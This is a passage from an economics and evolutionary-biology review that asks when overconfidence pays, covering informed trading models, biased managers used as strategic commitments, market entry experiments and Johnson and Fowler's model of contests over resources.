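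On a scale where two rational funds earn 16 each, the overconfident fund earns 16.2 and its rival 14.5 once the market maker has adjusted the price. Nearly all of the overconfident fund's lead comes from the rival's loss. Without the adjustment, it would have earned only 15.5, so in this case the rival's retreat would not have made up for the overconfident fund's mistake.

The formulas also show how overconfident a trader can be and still earn more than a rational rival. When the error's variance equals the value's, he must believe the error's variance is more than a quarter of its true size. When the error's variance is twice the value's, he must believe it is more than about 58% of its true size. A trader with worse information can therefore exaggerate its quality less before he loses this advantage.

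Funds that study different aspects of a company may not trade less when their rivals trade more. Zhou and Zhen (2021), in *On the Impacts of Overconfidence under Information Diversity*, consider two groups of traders with information about independent components of a share's value. When one group becomes more overconfident and trades more, the price can become less sensitive to orders, which leads the other group to trade more and earn more. The groups' trades are strategic complements in this case, whereas the trades of two funds with the same signal are substitutes.

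Noise traders can also respond if they are free to choose when to trade. In *Concentrated trading and the survival of overconfident traders*, the market maker worries less about an overconfident insider's orders, so she charges less for trading when he is active. The lower charge attracts noise traders, whose orders help hide his, and he earns more than a rational insider.

### How many overconfident traders a market can hold

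Fischer and Verrecchia extended the shared-signal model to any number of informed traders and added selection. Some of these traders are "heuristic", meaning they overreact to their private signal. They may overrate its accuracy or neglect what they knew before it arrived. Everybody also sees a public report, a noisier version of the private signal. The market maker sets the price from the report and the total order, and adds a charge for the cost of holding shares.

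Fischer and Verrecchia found that selection leads to a single stable mix of heuristic and rational traders. Only heuristic traders remain if there are few informed traders, but both types survive if there are many. The heuristic share approaches zero as the number of informed traders grows without limit.

A simplified calculation shows why the share of heuristic traders depends on the number of informed traders. Suppose there is no public report, the price always rises by 1 for each unit ordered, and each heuristic trader overreacts by 25%. Four heuristic traders are enough to push the price to the value their signal justifies, however many rational traders there are. Nobody then earns anything from the signal. A fifth heuristic trader would push the price too far, and the rational traders would profit by trading in the opposite direction. Selection would therefore make all the traders heuristic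 in a market with three informed traders, but would limit them to 4% in a market with 100.

Better public reports also reduce the heuristic share, because they leave less private information for aggressive traders to exploit. If the report is as good as the private signal, heuristic traders disappear. Fischer and Verrecchia infer that if such traders cause prices to overreact, the overreaction should be greatest for companies that disclose least. They doubt that the prediction about heuristic traders' share would be easy to test, since that would require a good measure of who is trading heuristically.

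Rivals can plausibly observe overconfidence in two large funds whose managers have public reputations, but this is less plausible in a crowd of small traders, none of whom can move the price.

### Traders who take the price as given

Hirshleifer and Luo (2000), in *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, asked whether overconfidence could be profitable in a market of many small traders. They distinguish their explanation from those of Kyle and Wang, Benos, and Fischer and Verrecchia. In those models, they point out, trading more aggressively lowers a trader's expected profit unless other traders change what they do. In their own model, each trader is too small to affect the price, so no one has a reason to trade less when another trader is aggressive.

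The market has rational traders, overconfident traders and noise traders. The rational and overconfident traders all see the same signal about an asset's payoff. When noise traders buy, they push the price above what the signal justifies, so the other two groups can expect to profit by selling to them. Both groups limit how much they sell, because they dislike risk and the payoff remains uncertain. Overconfident traders think the signal has removed more of that uncertainty than it has, so they sell more than rational traders do.

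The more profitable type grows, whichever it is, and the market always converges to the same mix. The long-run share of overconfident traders among the informed is

a²·σx²·σc²·σθ² / (σε² − σc²),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here a is the traders' aversion to risk, σx² is the variance of the noise traders' total order, and σθ² is the variance of the asset's payoff. The true variance of the signal's error is σε², and σc² is the smaller variance that overconfident traders believe in.

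With a, σθ² and σε² all equal to 1, and σx² and σc² equal to 0.5, the share is 0.25/0.5, or one half. Hirshleifer and Luo's profit formulas then give these averages:

| Overconfident share of informed traders | Rational trader's profit | Overconfident trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Half | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Almost all | 0.222 | 0.167 |

In the first row, a lone overconfident trader earns 50% more than the rational traders. When noise traders buy one unit per informed trader, each rational trader sells one unit and the overconfident trader sells 1.5. He also trades on the signal, buying after good news and selling after bad news, but this earns nothing on average because the price already reflects the signal correctly.

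As overconfident traders become more common, their bets on the signal push the price too far and begin to lose money. Rational traders take the other side and gain. When half the traders are overconfident, their losses on these bets cancel the extra profit they make from noise traders. Both types then earn 0.200, less than the 0.250 that rational traders earned on their own.

More noise trading raises the overconfident share. In the example, doubling the variance of the noise traders' orders to 1 drives rational traders out of the market. More extreme overconfidence lowers the share. If overconfident traders believe the variance of the signal's error is 0.2 instead of 0.5, they end up as one-eighth of the informed traders. They disappear if they think the signal is perfect, or if there is no noise trading.

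Fischer and Verrecchia reached the opposite conclusion about noise trading. In their model, more of it reduces the heuristic share, because the price becomes less sensitive to informed orders and a heuristic trader's orders do less to drive rivals away. Comparing markets with different amounts of noise trading could therefore help show which of the two mechanisms is at work.

### Is it skill with information, or more risk?

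Hirshleifer and Luo say that overconfident traders profit by trading more heavily on valid information than rational traders do. They contrast this with earlier work by De Long and co-authors, in which traders who underestimate risk earn more because they hold more of a risky asset that pays a premium. Hirshleifer and Luo rule out that premium by assuming that for every unit of the asset somebody owns, somebody else owes one.

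Their equations do not support their further claim that exaggerated forecasts would raise profits even if overconfident traders judged risk correctly. A trader who exaggerated his forecast but judged risk correctly would sell noise traders one unit, like any rational trader. He would also bet on the signal, and that bet earns nothing when he is alone and loses money when others share his error. All of the extra profit in the model comes from underestimating risk. The signal matters because it shows informed traders how far noise trading has moved the price, but rational traders see that equally well.

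The advantage therefore comes from bearing more risk, as De Long's does, although the risky position is different. In the first row of the table, the overconfident trader's profit is 50% higher than a rational trader's, but its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies, is about 76% higher. After a deduction for risk based on the model's preferences, the rational trader gains 0.125 on average and the overconfident trader loses 0.031. If his beliefs were accurate, the overconfident trader would rather stay out of the market than hold the positions he takes.

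This follows from price-taking, whatever the particular numbers. A rational trader who cannot affect the price chooses the position with the highest expected utility, so a trader with mistaken beliefs can at best match him. If types spread according to expected utility, overconfident traders would become less common whatever their share. In Kyle and Wang's market, by contrast, an overconfident trader can have higher expected utility as well as higher expected profit, because his rival behaves differently.

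Hirshleifer and Luo defend selection by profit because traders copy others after seeing little of their record, and a single result is better evidence of profit than of risk. This is reasonable for people who imitate last year's winners. Fischer and Verrecchia mention the competing view that expected utility is the right measure, but they did not have to choose, because the two measures coincide when traders are indifferent to risk, as theirs are.

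A third standard is literal survival. Nobody goes bankrupt in Hirshleifer and Luo's model, and only a type's average profit counts. If a large loss forced a trader to leave the market, overconfident traders would face that risk more often because they take bigger positions. A type could then shrink despite having the higher average profit.

Rational traders can also respond before trading begins, by deciding whether to buy information. *Overconfidence and market efficiency with heterogeneous agents* (García, Sangiorgi and Urošević, 2004) studies price-takers who choose whether to buy a signal. Overconfident traders overvalue the signal, so they are the first to buy it, and their aggressive trading reveals more of it through the price. Fewer rational traders then find it worth buying.

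As long as some rational traders still buy the signal, the two effects cancel exactly. García and colleagues found that prices are then as informative as in a fully rational market, and rational traders earn the same profits and are equally well off. Some rational traders stop buying the signal, but they save its cost, so any harm from overconfidence falls on the overconfident traders.

### Errors that do not pay

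A trader who underestimates risk takes the same position he otherwise would, but makes it larger. That helps only if the position is a good one, so the result depends on what other mistakes he makes.

The representativeness heuristic can lead people to give too much weight to new information. In *Can representativeness heuristic traders survive in a competitive securities market?*, Luo (2013) found that traders who use it may earn more than rational ones. As in Luo's model with Hirshleifer, these traders profit more from the mispricing that noise traders create.

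*On the survival of earnings fixated traders in an informational environment* (2018) gives a counterexample. Its traders fixate on a company's earnings, so they underestimate both the average and the variance of its shares' payoff. They earn less than rational traders on average and disappear in the long run. The paper presents this as evidence against the popular idea that irrational traders exploit noise traders better because they underestimate risk.

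The counterexample narrows that idea but does not overturn the earlier model. Hirshleifer and Luo's overconfident traders make a single mistake about the signal, which leaves them too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news. They differ from traders who are always too pessimistic about the payoff.

Overconfidence can also persist when there are no rational traders to outperform. *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2018) models a market with no noise traders and no market maker. Each trader believes his own signal is more accurate than the others think it is, and thinks the others trade too much on poor information. Traders know their orders move the price, so they trade cautiously.

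In the one-period version, the N traders trade only if each believes that the others' typical error is more than 2 + 2/(N − 2) times his own. This threshold is 2.25 with ten traders and approaches 2 as the number grows. If they disagree less than that, each wants to hold back more than the others, and trade stops. Kyle and colleagues found numerically that the same condition applies when trading is continuous, and that more disagreement makes the market more liquid, so orders move the price less.

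These traders deal only with one another, so their profits add up to zero. Overconfidence explains why they trade, but it doesn't make them richer as a group. The model has no selection between types, so it can't show that overconfidence would survive competition from rational traders.

### A laboratory market

Wang, Friedman and Bowen, in *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, tested how overconfidence affects profits when people trade for real money. They ran 20 online sessions with 112 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Eight people traded in each session, over 14 paid periods of three minutes each. The asset they traded paid 300 or 100 points at the end of each period, with equal probability.

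Before trading, each participant saw two balls drawn from a hidden bag. Each ball had a 60% chance of indicating the true payoff if the bag was low-precision, and an 80% chance if it was high-precision. Participants then stated the probability that the asset would pay 300. If both balls from a low-precision bag pointed to 300, the correct answer was about 69%. A participant who said 85% was overconfident by 16 percentage points, and one who said 60% was underconfident by 9.

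The sessions differed in what traders knew about one another's information. In the first setting, all traders had signals of the same precision, low in some periods and high in others, and they knew this. In the second, half had low-precision signals and half had high-precision ones, and the experimenters announced this. In the third, the mix was the same, but traders knew only that others' signals might differ in precision from their own. Wang and colleagues regard this ambiguous setting as the most realistic.

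They also ran six of the 20 sessions with returning participants who had earned above-average profits. Among these experienced traders, overconfidence raised profits in some of the settings where people knew how precise the signals were, but lowered them in the ambiguous setting. Because the asset paid everybody the same amount, trading could only move money between participants, so any gains the overconfident made came from others in the session.

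Prices generally reacted too little to the traders' combined information, but their relationship with overconfidence again differed between the settings. In experienced sessions with an announced mix, a 10-percentage-point rise in average overconfidence was associated with a final price about 67 points further in the direction the information supported. In the ambiguous setting, the same rise was associated with a price about 29 points less far in that direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that people with poor signals may have relied more on market prices when they knew that others had better signals.

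These results don't clearly support either theory of why overconfidence pays. Nobody told participants how overconfident the others were, so rivals had little chance to give way to a particular trader, and the experiment included no separate group of noise traders to exploit. Both theories also require overconfident people to trade more aggressively, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that greater overconfidence led to more trades, and some evidence that it led people to trade at worse prices. The comparison among experienced traders also rests on only two sessions in each of the three groups.

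The experiment is more informative about whether overconfidence is a single trait. People who overstated the probability also tended to overstate the asset's value, with a correlation of 0.52 in the inexperienced sessions. Neither measure was strongly correlated with overplacement, the tendency to rank oneself too high among others, and the correlation for overstating the probability was only 0.05. A fund that wanted a manager who trades too boldly on his information therefore could not rely on choosing someone who boasts of being better than his rivals.

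Market experience had no systematic effect on overplacement either. Hirshleifer and Luo note that traders may fail to learn from their results because people tend to credit themselves for their gains and blame circumstances for their losses.

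## Why would overconfidence help a firm against its competitors?

In most large companies, hired managers set output and prices, while the owners decide whom to hire and how to pay them. An owner can therefore give a firm a non-maximizing disposition without waiting for selection to spread it. Economists call this strategic delegation, and the first models were about pay.

### Paying managers for something other than profit

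Suppose an owner in the two-firm market rewards the manager for profit plus 3 for every unit sold. The manager then maximizes x(12 − x − y) + 3x, which equals x(15 − x − y). A manager who knows the true number is 12 therefore behaves exactly like one who believes it is 15. If the rival knows about the bonus, it cuts its output to 3 and the firm earns 18. The owner can recover the cost of the bonus by offering a lower salary.

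Vickers found in 1985 that when firms compete on quantity, the best contracts for owners partly reward managers for outperforming rivals, which makes the managers more aggressive. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that owners pay managers more for an extra unit than the profit it brings in. Owners distort pay less when they are unsure of their costs in advance, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, concluded that delegating decisions to managers brings firms that compete on quantity closer to perfect competition.

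Owners can get the same result by choosing managers for their beliefs. If each owner picks how far the manager overestimates demand, both settle on a manager who believes demand is 14.4, the same belief that selection led to earlier. Each firm's profit then falls from 16 to 11.52.

Evidence that companies set pay this way is weak. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin tested a model in which owners reward or penalize managers for sales because of what rivals will do, and the results did not confirm its predictions.

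### Why character may bind where a contract does not

A sales bonus influences a rival only if the rival believes the bonus is still in force. Suppose the rival has seen the contract and plans to make 3 units. The owner can then privately cancel the bonus and, like a mimic, earn 20.25 instead of 18. A rival that expects this will ignore the contract and make 4 units.

A manager's conviction is harder to cancel. A manager who believes the figure is 15 goes on making 6 units even if his pay depends only on profit, because he thinks that output is the most profitable. Schroeder, Tremblay and Tremblay (2022) argue in *CEO confidence bias and strategic choice* that tying chief executives' pay to profit doesn't correct their mistaken beliefs about how to earn it. Englmaier (2010) adds in *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers* that a firm may still be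 able to hire a biased manager where regulation, or the difficulty of writing an enforceable contract, rules out distorted pay.

The protection isn't complete, though. An owner who knows the size of the manager's error could secretly charge him 3 for every unit sold, which would make him behave like a manager with accurate beliefs. The owner could also overrule him. Overconfidence is a stronger commitment than a pay contract only if such interference is impractical. Replacing the manager would undo the commitment too, but rivals are more likely to notice a new chief executive than a new clause in a contract.

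Schroeder and colleagues assume that rivals know what the manager believes, and that owners can find out how confident each candidate is before hiring.

### Competing on price

If firms set prices, an owner wants the manager to behave differently. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each firm's unit sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With accurate managers, each firm charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32.

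If the first firm's managers believe the 12 is 13, they charge about 4.27. The rival responds by raising its price to 4.07. The overconfident firm earns 32.14, a gain of 0.14, but its rival gains more than 1. If both firms make this error, each earns 33.2. Overconfidence therefore raises both firms' profits here, at buyers' expense. Under quantity competition, it lowered both firms' profits and buyers gained.

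The best pay contract is also reversed, since the owner would have to charge an accurate manager 0.5 for each unit sold to get the same price from him. Fershtman and Judd likewise found that managers receive less than the profit from an extra unit under price competition, and Sklivas found that delegation moves the market towards collusion. An owner who uses sales bonuses therefore has to know how the firms compete, whereas hiring a manager who is optimistic about demand shifts the firm's choice in the right direction either way.

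Englmaier and Reisinger (2014), in *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, also found that owners hire the same kind of manager whether firms compete on price or quantity, but in their model that manager is aggressive. This seems to conflict with the example, in which the overconfident firm charges more. A likely explanation is that the firms in their model also compete in cost-cutting research, as Schroeder and colleagues describe it. The bias can then make managers do more research under either kind of competition.

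Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, found that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether both firms set prices, both set quantities, or one sets a price and the other a quantity. With straight-line demand and constant costs, owners have enough control if they can base a manager's reward on a mixture of the firm's profit and its rival's.

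### When underconfidence pays

A small bias helps a firm if the rival's response to it raises the firm's profit. Using this rule, Schroeder and colleagues find that when one firm sets its output and the other sets its price, both owners should hire underconfident managers.

| | Effect on the firm when its rival raises its own price or output | Rival's response when the firm raises its price or output | Bias that pays |
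|---|---|---|---|
| **Both set output** | Harmful | Makes less | Overconfidence |
| **Both set prices** | Helpful | Charges more | Overconfidence |
| **Firm sets output, rival sets price** | Helpful | Charges less | Underconfidence |
| **Firm sets price, rival sets output** | Harmful | Makes more | Underconfidence |

In the market for similar products, a firm that fixes its output gains about 0.2 if its managers underestimate the 12 by 1, because the rival keeps its price higher. A firm that fixes its price gains nearly as much from the same mistake, because its lower price leads the rival to produce less.

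Schroeder and colleagues suggest that advertising can work the same way. A small challenger may run ads that take customers from the market leader, while the leader's ads attract new customers to both firms. If the challenger advertises more, the leader has less reason to enlarge the market. If the leader advertises more, the challenger has more customers to take. Each firm therefore does better with a manager who underrates advertising.

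Their general claim that overconfidence pays whenever both firms' choices are strategic substitutes assumes that when one side does more, the other is harmed. The neighbours who share a flood wall are an exception, because each does less work when the other does more, but still benefits from the other's work.

Managers can also misjudge how closely a rival's product competes with their own. In *CEO Bias and Product Substitutability in Oligopoly Games* (2022), the same three economists find that, in a standard model with linear demand, owners competing on quantity hire managers who underestimate how close a substitute the rival's product is. These managers give too little weight to the rival's output and produce more, so the rival produces less.

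In the two-firm market, where the products are identical, that paper's formula implies that each manager thinks the rival's units lower the price by only two-thirds as much as they actually do. Each firm then makes 4.5 units and earns 13.5, as the spiteful firms did earlier.

### The number of competitors

*CEO Overconfidence and Overinvestment Under Product Market Competition* (Yu, 2014) studies firms that hire a chief executive to decide on both research and output. As competition intensifies, owners at first choose more overconfident executives, then less overconfident ones. When the market is close to perfect competition, every firm hires a realist.

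The two-firm market gives a similar pattern, even without research, if more firms join it and each owner chooses the manager's belief.

| Number of firms | Overestimate that owners choose | Profit per firm | Profit per firm if all managers were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.32 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.07 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 1.19 |

A monopolist has no rival to influence. With one rival, an extra unit of output leads that rival to cut half a unit. With nine rivals, the cuts add up to nine-tenths of a unit, so looking bold is even more tempting. But every owner has the same temptation, and ten firms with accurate managers already produce almost 11 of the 12 units that would bring the price down to zero. The bias shrinks in a crowded market because the price would fall below zero if all ten managers overestimated demand by more than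 1.2.

### Research, and advantages that don't come from rivals

In *Managerial optimism and investment choice* (Englmaier, 2010), firms first spend on research to lower their costs and then compete on quantity. They want overoptimistic managers because a firm with lower costs produces more, which leads its rival to produce less.

In Englmaier's model of research tournaments, firms also hire overoptimistic managers, but for nearly the opposite reason. Two firms sell identical products and compete on price, so the firm with lower costs takes the whole market and can charge up to its rival's cost. The managers care about winning. An overoptimistic manager thinks his firm has a head start, so he spends less on research.

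Suppose that luck can raise or lower each of two firms' costs by up to 1, that winning is worth 2 to a manager, and that cutting costs by r requires spending r²/2 on research. Accurate managers each cut costs by 1 and spend 0.5. Each firm's average profit before research spending is 0.33, so each loses 0.17. Managers who imagine a head start of 1 cut costs by only 0.5 and spend 0.125. Average profit before research spending is still 0.33, because it depends on the gap between the two firms' costs and both firms cut by the same amount, so each firm now earns 0.21.

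Owners want managers to be most overoptimistic when luck matters moderately. In the example, owners want an imagined head start of 1 if luck can move costs by up to 1, but only 0.75 if it can move them by up to 0.5. When luck matters little, a small imagined head start is enough to convince a manager that the contest is nearly won. When luck can move costs by up to 2, owners want no bias, because even accurate managers see little point in spending heavily.

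In this model, a manager's spending depends only on his own belief, so hiring an overoptimist doesn't make the rival spend less. An owner whose rival has an accurate manager still gains from hiring one, with an average profit of about 0.02 instead of a loss of 0.17. The bias offsets a reward for winning that would otherwise make managers overspend. It would do so even if the rival didn't know about it, although Englmaier describes the bias as a commitment.

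Gervais, Heaton and Odean give another reason to hire overconfident managers, unrelated to competitors. Overconfidence commits a manager to making the effort to learn about possible projects, so a firm may find him more attractive than a rational one. Too much overconfidence hurts the manager, because he accepts pay contracts that expose him to excessive risk. Evidence that companies prefer confident executives would therefore not show that those executives intimidate competitors.

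### Getting into a market first

Overconfidence can also affect when a firm acts. Suppose each firm in the two-firm market has a cost per unit of either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and knows only its own. Each can fix its output early, or wait to see whether the other has done so. Firms that think their costs are low fix their output early, and the others wait.

Now suppose one firm's managers mistake a high cost for a low one 10% of the time, and the rival knows this. They go early 55% of the time instead of 50%. Their firm's average profit rises from 12.96 to 13.19, while the rival's falls to 12.50. When they make the mistake, they earn less than they would have by waiting. But their firm gains overall because the rival, knowing they are more likely to go early, produces slightly less whenever it goes early itself. If the high cost is 5 instead of 2, the losses from the mistakes outweigh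 this gain, and the firm's average profit falls from 11.43 to 11.36.

Whalley and Zhang (2019), in *The Impact of Optimism on the Order and Timing of Entry*, consider two firms that can each pay a fixed sum to enter a new market where demand fluctuates. The first to enter has the market to itself until the second arrives. Whalley and Zhang show that a firm with higher costs and lower revenues can enter first if its founder is optimistic about growth and its disadvantage is not too great.

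Optimism makes the founder willing to enter at a lower level of demand. It also means that if the rival entered first, the founder would soon follow, which would cut short the rival's time alone in the market. Entering first is then worth less to the rival, so it waits for higher demand.

Suppose entry costs firm A 100 and firm B 97. A firm's yearly revenue equals the level of demand if it shares the market and twice that if it is alone. Demand grows by 2% a year on average, with a volatility of 20%, and the firms discount future revenue at 8% a year. If both firms realistically expect 2% growth, B is willing to lead once demand reaches 3.84 and A only at 4.04, so B enters first. If A's founder instead expects 3% growth, A is willing to lead at 3.72, while B now holds back until 3.89. A therefore enters first, just before demand reaches 3.89.

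But going first can still leave firm A worse off. At that point, leading is really worth about 8.1 to A, while following B would have been worth 10.5, so a realistic founder would have let B go first. The same optimism does benefit A if both firms have costs of 100: A enters at 4.06, where leading is worth 12.4 and following 11.4. Optimism therefore helps a firm when it delays an equal rival, but not when it makes the firm enter ahead of a sufficiently stronger one.

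This advantage also requires that founders can't drop their optimism at will. Whalley and Zhang cite evidence that optimism is a fairly stable trait and that people who became self-employed were more optimistic even beforehand.

An established firm may try to keep newcomers out by threatening to make entry unprofitable. *Entrepreneurial Optimism and Creative Destruction* (Persson and Seiler, 2018) shows that optimistic founders can weaken such threats. In the two-firm market, suppose entry costs 10 and the established firm fixes its output at 6, which a founder sees before deciding whether to enter. A realistic founder would make 3 units and earn 9, less than the cost of entry, so he stays out and the established firm earns 36.

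A founder who believes the 12 is 18 would enter anyway and make 6 units, which would bring the price down to zero. To keep him out, the established firm would have to make almost 11.7 units and would earn about 3.8. It earns more, 4.5, if it cuts its output to 3 and lets him in. The founder then makes 7.5 units and earns 11.25, or 1.25 after the cost of entry. Buyers get 10.5 units instead of 6.

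All of this requires the established firm to know how optimistic the founder is. If it expects a realist and fixes its output at 6, the founder enters anyway, the price falls to zero, and he loses the full 10.

### Entry without an audience

Laboratory experiments on entry come closer to this last case. In Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), participants started each round with $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. The highest-ranked entrants filled those places and shared $50, with more going to higher ranks. With two places, first place was worth $33 and second $17. Every other entrant lost $10, so the entrants as a group lost money once they outnumbered the places by more than five.

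In some rounds, ranks were random. In others, they depended on how well people did at puzzles or a quiz on sports and current events, and nobody learned their rank until the end. More people entered when ranks depended on skill, which lowered the entrants' total profit. Entry was highest in sessions where people had volunteered knowing that skill would count.

Camerer and Lovallo also asked participants to predict how many others would enter, and found that participants mostly did not underestimate the number. They expected the average entrant to lose money but expected to make money themselves.

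The result may not apply to everyone, because only men took part in six of the eight original sessions. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of more entry when skill counted. Sessions with volunteers who knew about the skill test had less entry, the opposite of the original finding. In a second experiment, which ranked participants by how well they added numbers, they found no effect of overconfidence on entry.

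In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) asked which kind of overconfidence leads people to enter a market. Their 160 participants took an easy quiz and a hard one, then chose which of the two to compete on. In each group of 40, one quiz had a $45 prize and the other a $90 prize. Participants received more tickets in a draw for the prize if they scored better relative to the other entrants.

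Two-thirds of participants chose the easy quiz, and doubling its prize made hardly any difference. Those who chose the easy quiz had expected winnings of $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the hard quiz. Of the 107 who competed on the easy quiz, 74 would have done better on the hard one.

On the easy quiz, participants underestimated their own scores, guessing an average of 5.9 correct answers when they had 7.0. But they underestimated other people's scores even more, so they thought they were ahead. Cain and colleagues conclude that excess entry comes from this overplacement and is a problem mainly in markets that look easy. Most of the models of managers and founders assume that they overestimate demand, growth or their firm's own advantages, so these results don't show that the people who enter too readily are the people the models describe.

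The experiments also left out the mechanism that makes overconfidence profitable in the models. Participants chose at the same time, so nobody could stay out because someone else seemed determined to enter. Suppose seven equally skilled people enter a round of Camerer and Lovallo's game with two places. On average they break even. If an eighth enters because he overrates himself, each entrant, including him, loses $1.25 on average. If the others had known he was certain to enter, one of them would have done better to stay out, and a second would have had nothing to gain by entering. If both had stayed out, the six remaining entrants, including him, would have made $1.67 each on average.

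## Does overconfidence pay in contests over resources, and does self-deception help?

Nobody in the entry experiments could see who else was overconfident, and the best-known evolutionary model of overconfidence doesn't depend on anyone seeing it either. The political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published the model in *Nature* in 2011 as *The evolution of overconfidence*. It concerns overestimation, specifically of one's own strength in a fight.

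Two individuals come across a resource worth r, and each decides whether to claim it without knowing what the other will do. If only one claims it, that one gets r and the other gets nothing. If neither claims it, both get nothing. If both claim it, they fight and each loses c. The stronger one also takes the resource, for a net payoff of r − c.

Each individual knows its own strength but misjudges its rival's, and claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger. An overconfident individual adds a fixed amount to its own strength before comparing.

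### How large the prize has to be

Suppose that estimates of a rival's strength are either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability, and that all differences in strength are equally common. An individual that overrates itself by 1 point meets an unbiased rival. The extra point changes its decision only when the rival looks stronger by less than 1 point. In those cases, the rival is equally likely to be about 10 points weaker or about 10 points stronger.

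If the individual has overestimated its rival, it is really 9 to 10 points stronger, and it now claims a resource it would have left alone. A rival that much weaker claims only half the time, so the bolder decision earns r − c/2 on average. If the individual has underestimated its rival, it is really 10 to 11 points weaker. A rival that much stronger always claims, so the bolder decision loses c.

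Overconfidence is therefore advantageous if r − c/2 is greater than c, that is, if the resource is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives the same threshold for the version of the model with two possible errors. If r is 20 and c is 10, the individual gains 15 in the first situation and loses 10 in the second. If r is 12 and c is still 10, it gains 7 and loses 10.

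By the same calculation, an individual that underrates itself by 1 point does better than an accurate one only if the resource is worth less than a third of the cost of a fight. Between those two ratios, accurate individuals do best.

When the ratio is above 1.5, selection in this example settles on a bias of 10 points, the same size as the errors. The stronger side then always claims, but weaker rivals start more fights. If r is 20 and c is 10, the overconfident population loses twice as much to fights and unclaimed resources as an accurate one. But if the resource is worth more than six times the cost of a fight, the overconfident population is better off, because accurate individuals sometimes both hold back and leave the resource unclaimed.

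Overconfidence is easier to sustain when errors can be any size. Johnson and Fowler's threshold then falls to about 0.7, so overconfidence can spread even when a fight would do each side more damage than the resource is worth. Many of the extra claims now come in close contests, where a rival may not claim the resource even if it is stronger.

The exact threshold depends on how much individuals differ in strength. If errors follow a bell curve and all differences in strength are still equally common, the threshold is 0.8, and selection leads to the biases in this table. The unit is the standard deviation of the errors.

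| Value of the resource divided by the cost of a fight | Bias that selection settles on |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.24 (underconfidence) |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.0 |

Accurate self-assessment is stable here at only one ratio of the resource's value to the cost of a fight. If only extreme biases are available, a lasting mixture of bold and timid individuals can arise. Suppose the bold are so overconfident that they always claim the resource, and the timid so underconfident that they never do. If the resource is worth exactly what a fight costs, the population settles at two-thirds bold and one-third timid. If it is worth more than twice the cost, the whole population becomes bold.

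The overconfident individual gains by taking resources that a mistaken rival leaves undefended and by entering fights that it would have won but would otherwise have avoided. Neither gain requires the rival to notice the bias, because the rival acts on its own faulty estimate of the other side's strength and would act the same way against an accurate opponent. In the two-firm market, by contrast, the overconfident firm gained only because its rival knew about the error.

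### Bold behaviour or false belief?

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that hidden dispositions lose to payoff maximization, because the "unbiased" individual in Johnson and Fowler's model is not a payoff maximizer. It claims the resource whenever it thinks it is stronger, regardless of how the resource's value compares with the cost of a fight.

An individual with accurate beliefs that does weigh the two might, with r at 20 and c at 10, see a rival that looks half a point stronger. It knows that its estimates are always off by 10, so it is equally likely to be 9.5 points stronger than the rival or 10.5 points weaker. Claiming the resource would earn 15 on average in the first case and lose 10 in the second, an average gain of 2.5. It therefore claims, just as the overconfident individual does. In every row of the table, an accurate individual that maximized its payoff would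 claim in exactly the same situations as the biased one.

In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) distinguish cognitive biases, which concern what an individual believes, from outcome biases, which concern what it does. They criticize explanations based on conflict for neglecting this kind of distinction. They argue that outcome biases are suboptimal but cognitive biases can be optimal. A model can explain why individuals should act boldly without explaining why they should hold false beliefs.

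*The evolution of error*, which Johnson and Fowler wrote with two other researchers, appeared in the same issue of the same journal. It grants that the model's behaviour matches that of a fully informed rational actor who adds a particular risk premium to every decision. It defends false beliefs as a less demanding way to produce this behaviour, because brains can't easily track how likely and how harmful every possible mistake is, and a built-in bias needs much less information. The bias might also be faster, or easier to evolve from what already existed. Johnson and colleagues compare the bias to a smoke alarm, which engineers make sensitive enough to go off for burnt toast because missing a real fire would be far worse.

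Unlike an alarm designed for one job, a fixed bias has to work across contests with different stakes. In the table, the best bias ranges from mild underconfidence to substantial overconfidence, depending on those stakes. Someone with the right bias for valuable resources would pick too many fights over minor ones, while someone who weighed the stakes each time would do well in both. Whether false belief does better therefore depends on how much effort it takes to weigh the stakes, which the model doesn't measure. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that biases suited to the conditions in which humans evolved may cause damaging behaviour in modern conditions.

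### Contests in which the rival knows

In other models of contests, rivals can observe a player's bias. Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted*, studies a worker competing with an unbiased colleague who knows about the bias and reacts to it. If confidence makes the worker think that extra effort will produce more, a little overconfidence raises the chance of promotion, but too much lowers it. An underconfident worker always has a lower chance than an unbiased rival. However, a worker who wins more often by working harder is not necessarily better off.

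The effect of biased confidence also depends on the form of the contest. In a Tullock contest, a standard model of lobbying and similar rivalries, a player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. *Heterogeneity in Tournaments* (2024) shows that when the players have equal abilities and costs, biased confidence never raises both players' efforts in such a contest, although it can in tournaments where the highest output wins.

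In a Tullock contest with a prize of 100, two players with accurate beliefs each spend 25 on effort and earn 25 on average. If one of them believes that its effort counts double, it spends only about 22.8. Its rival, who knows this, still spends almost 25. The overconfident player earns slightly less than before, while the rival earns about 27.3. Visible overconfidence doesn't help here because an evenly matched rival has almost no reason to reduce its effort.

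### Believing one's own claims

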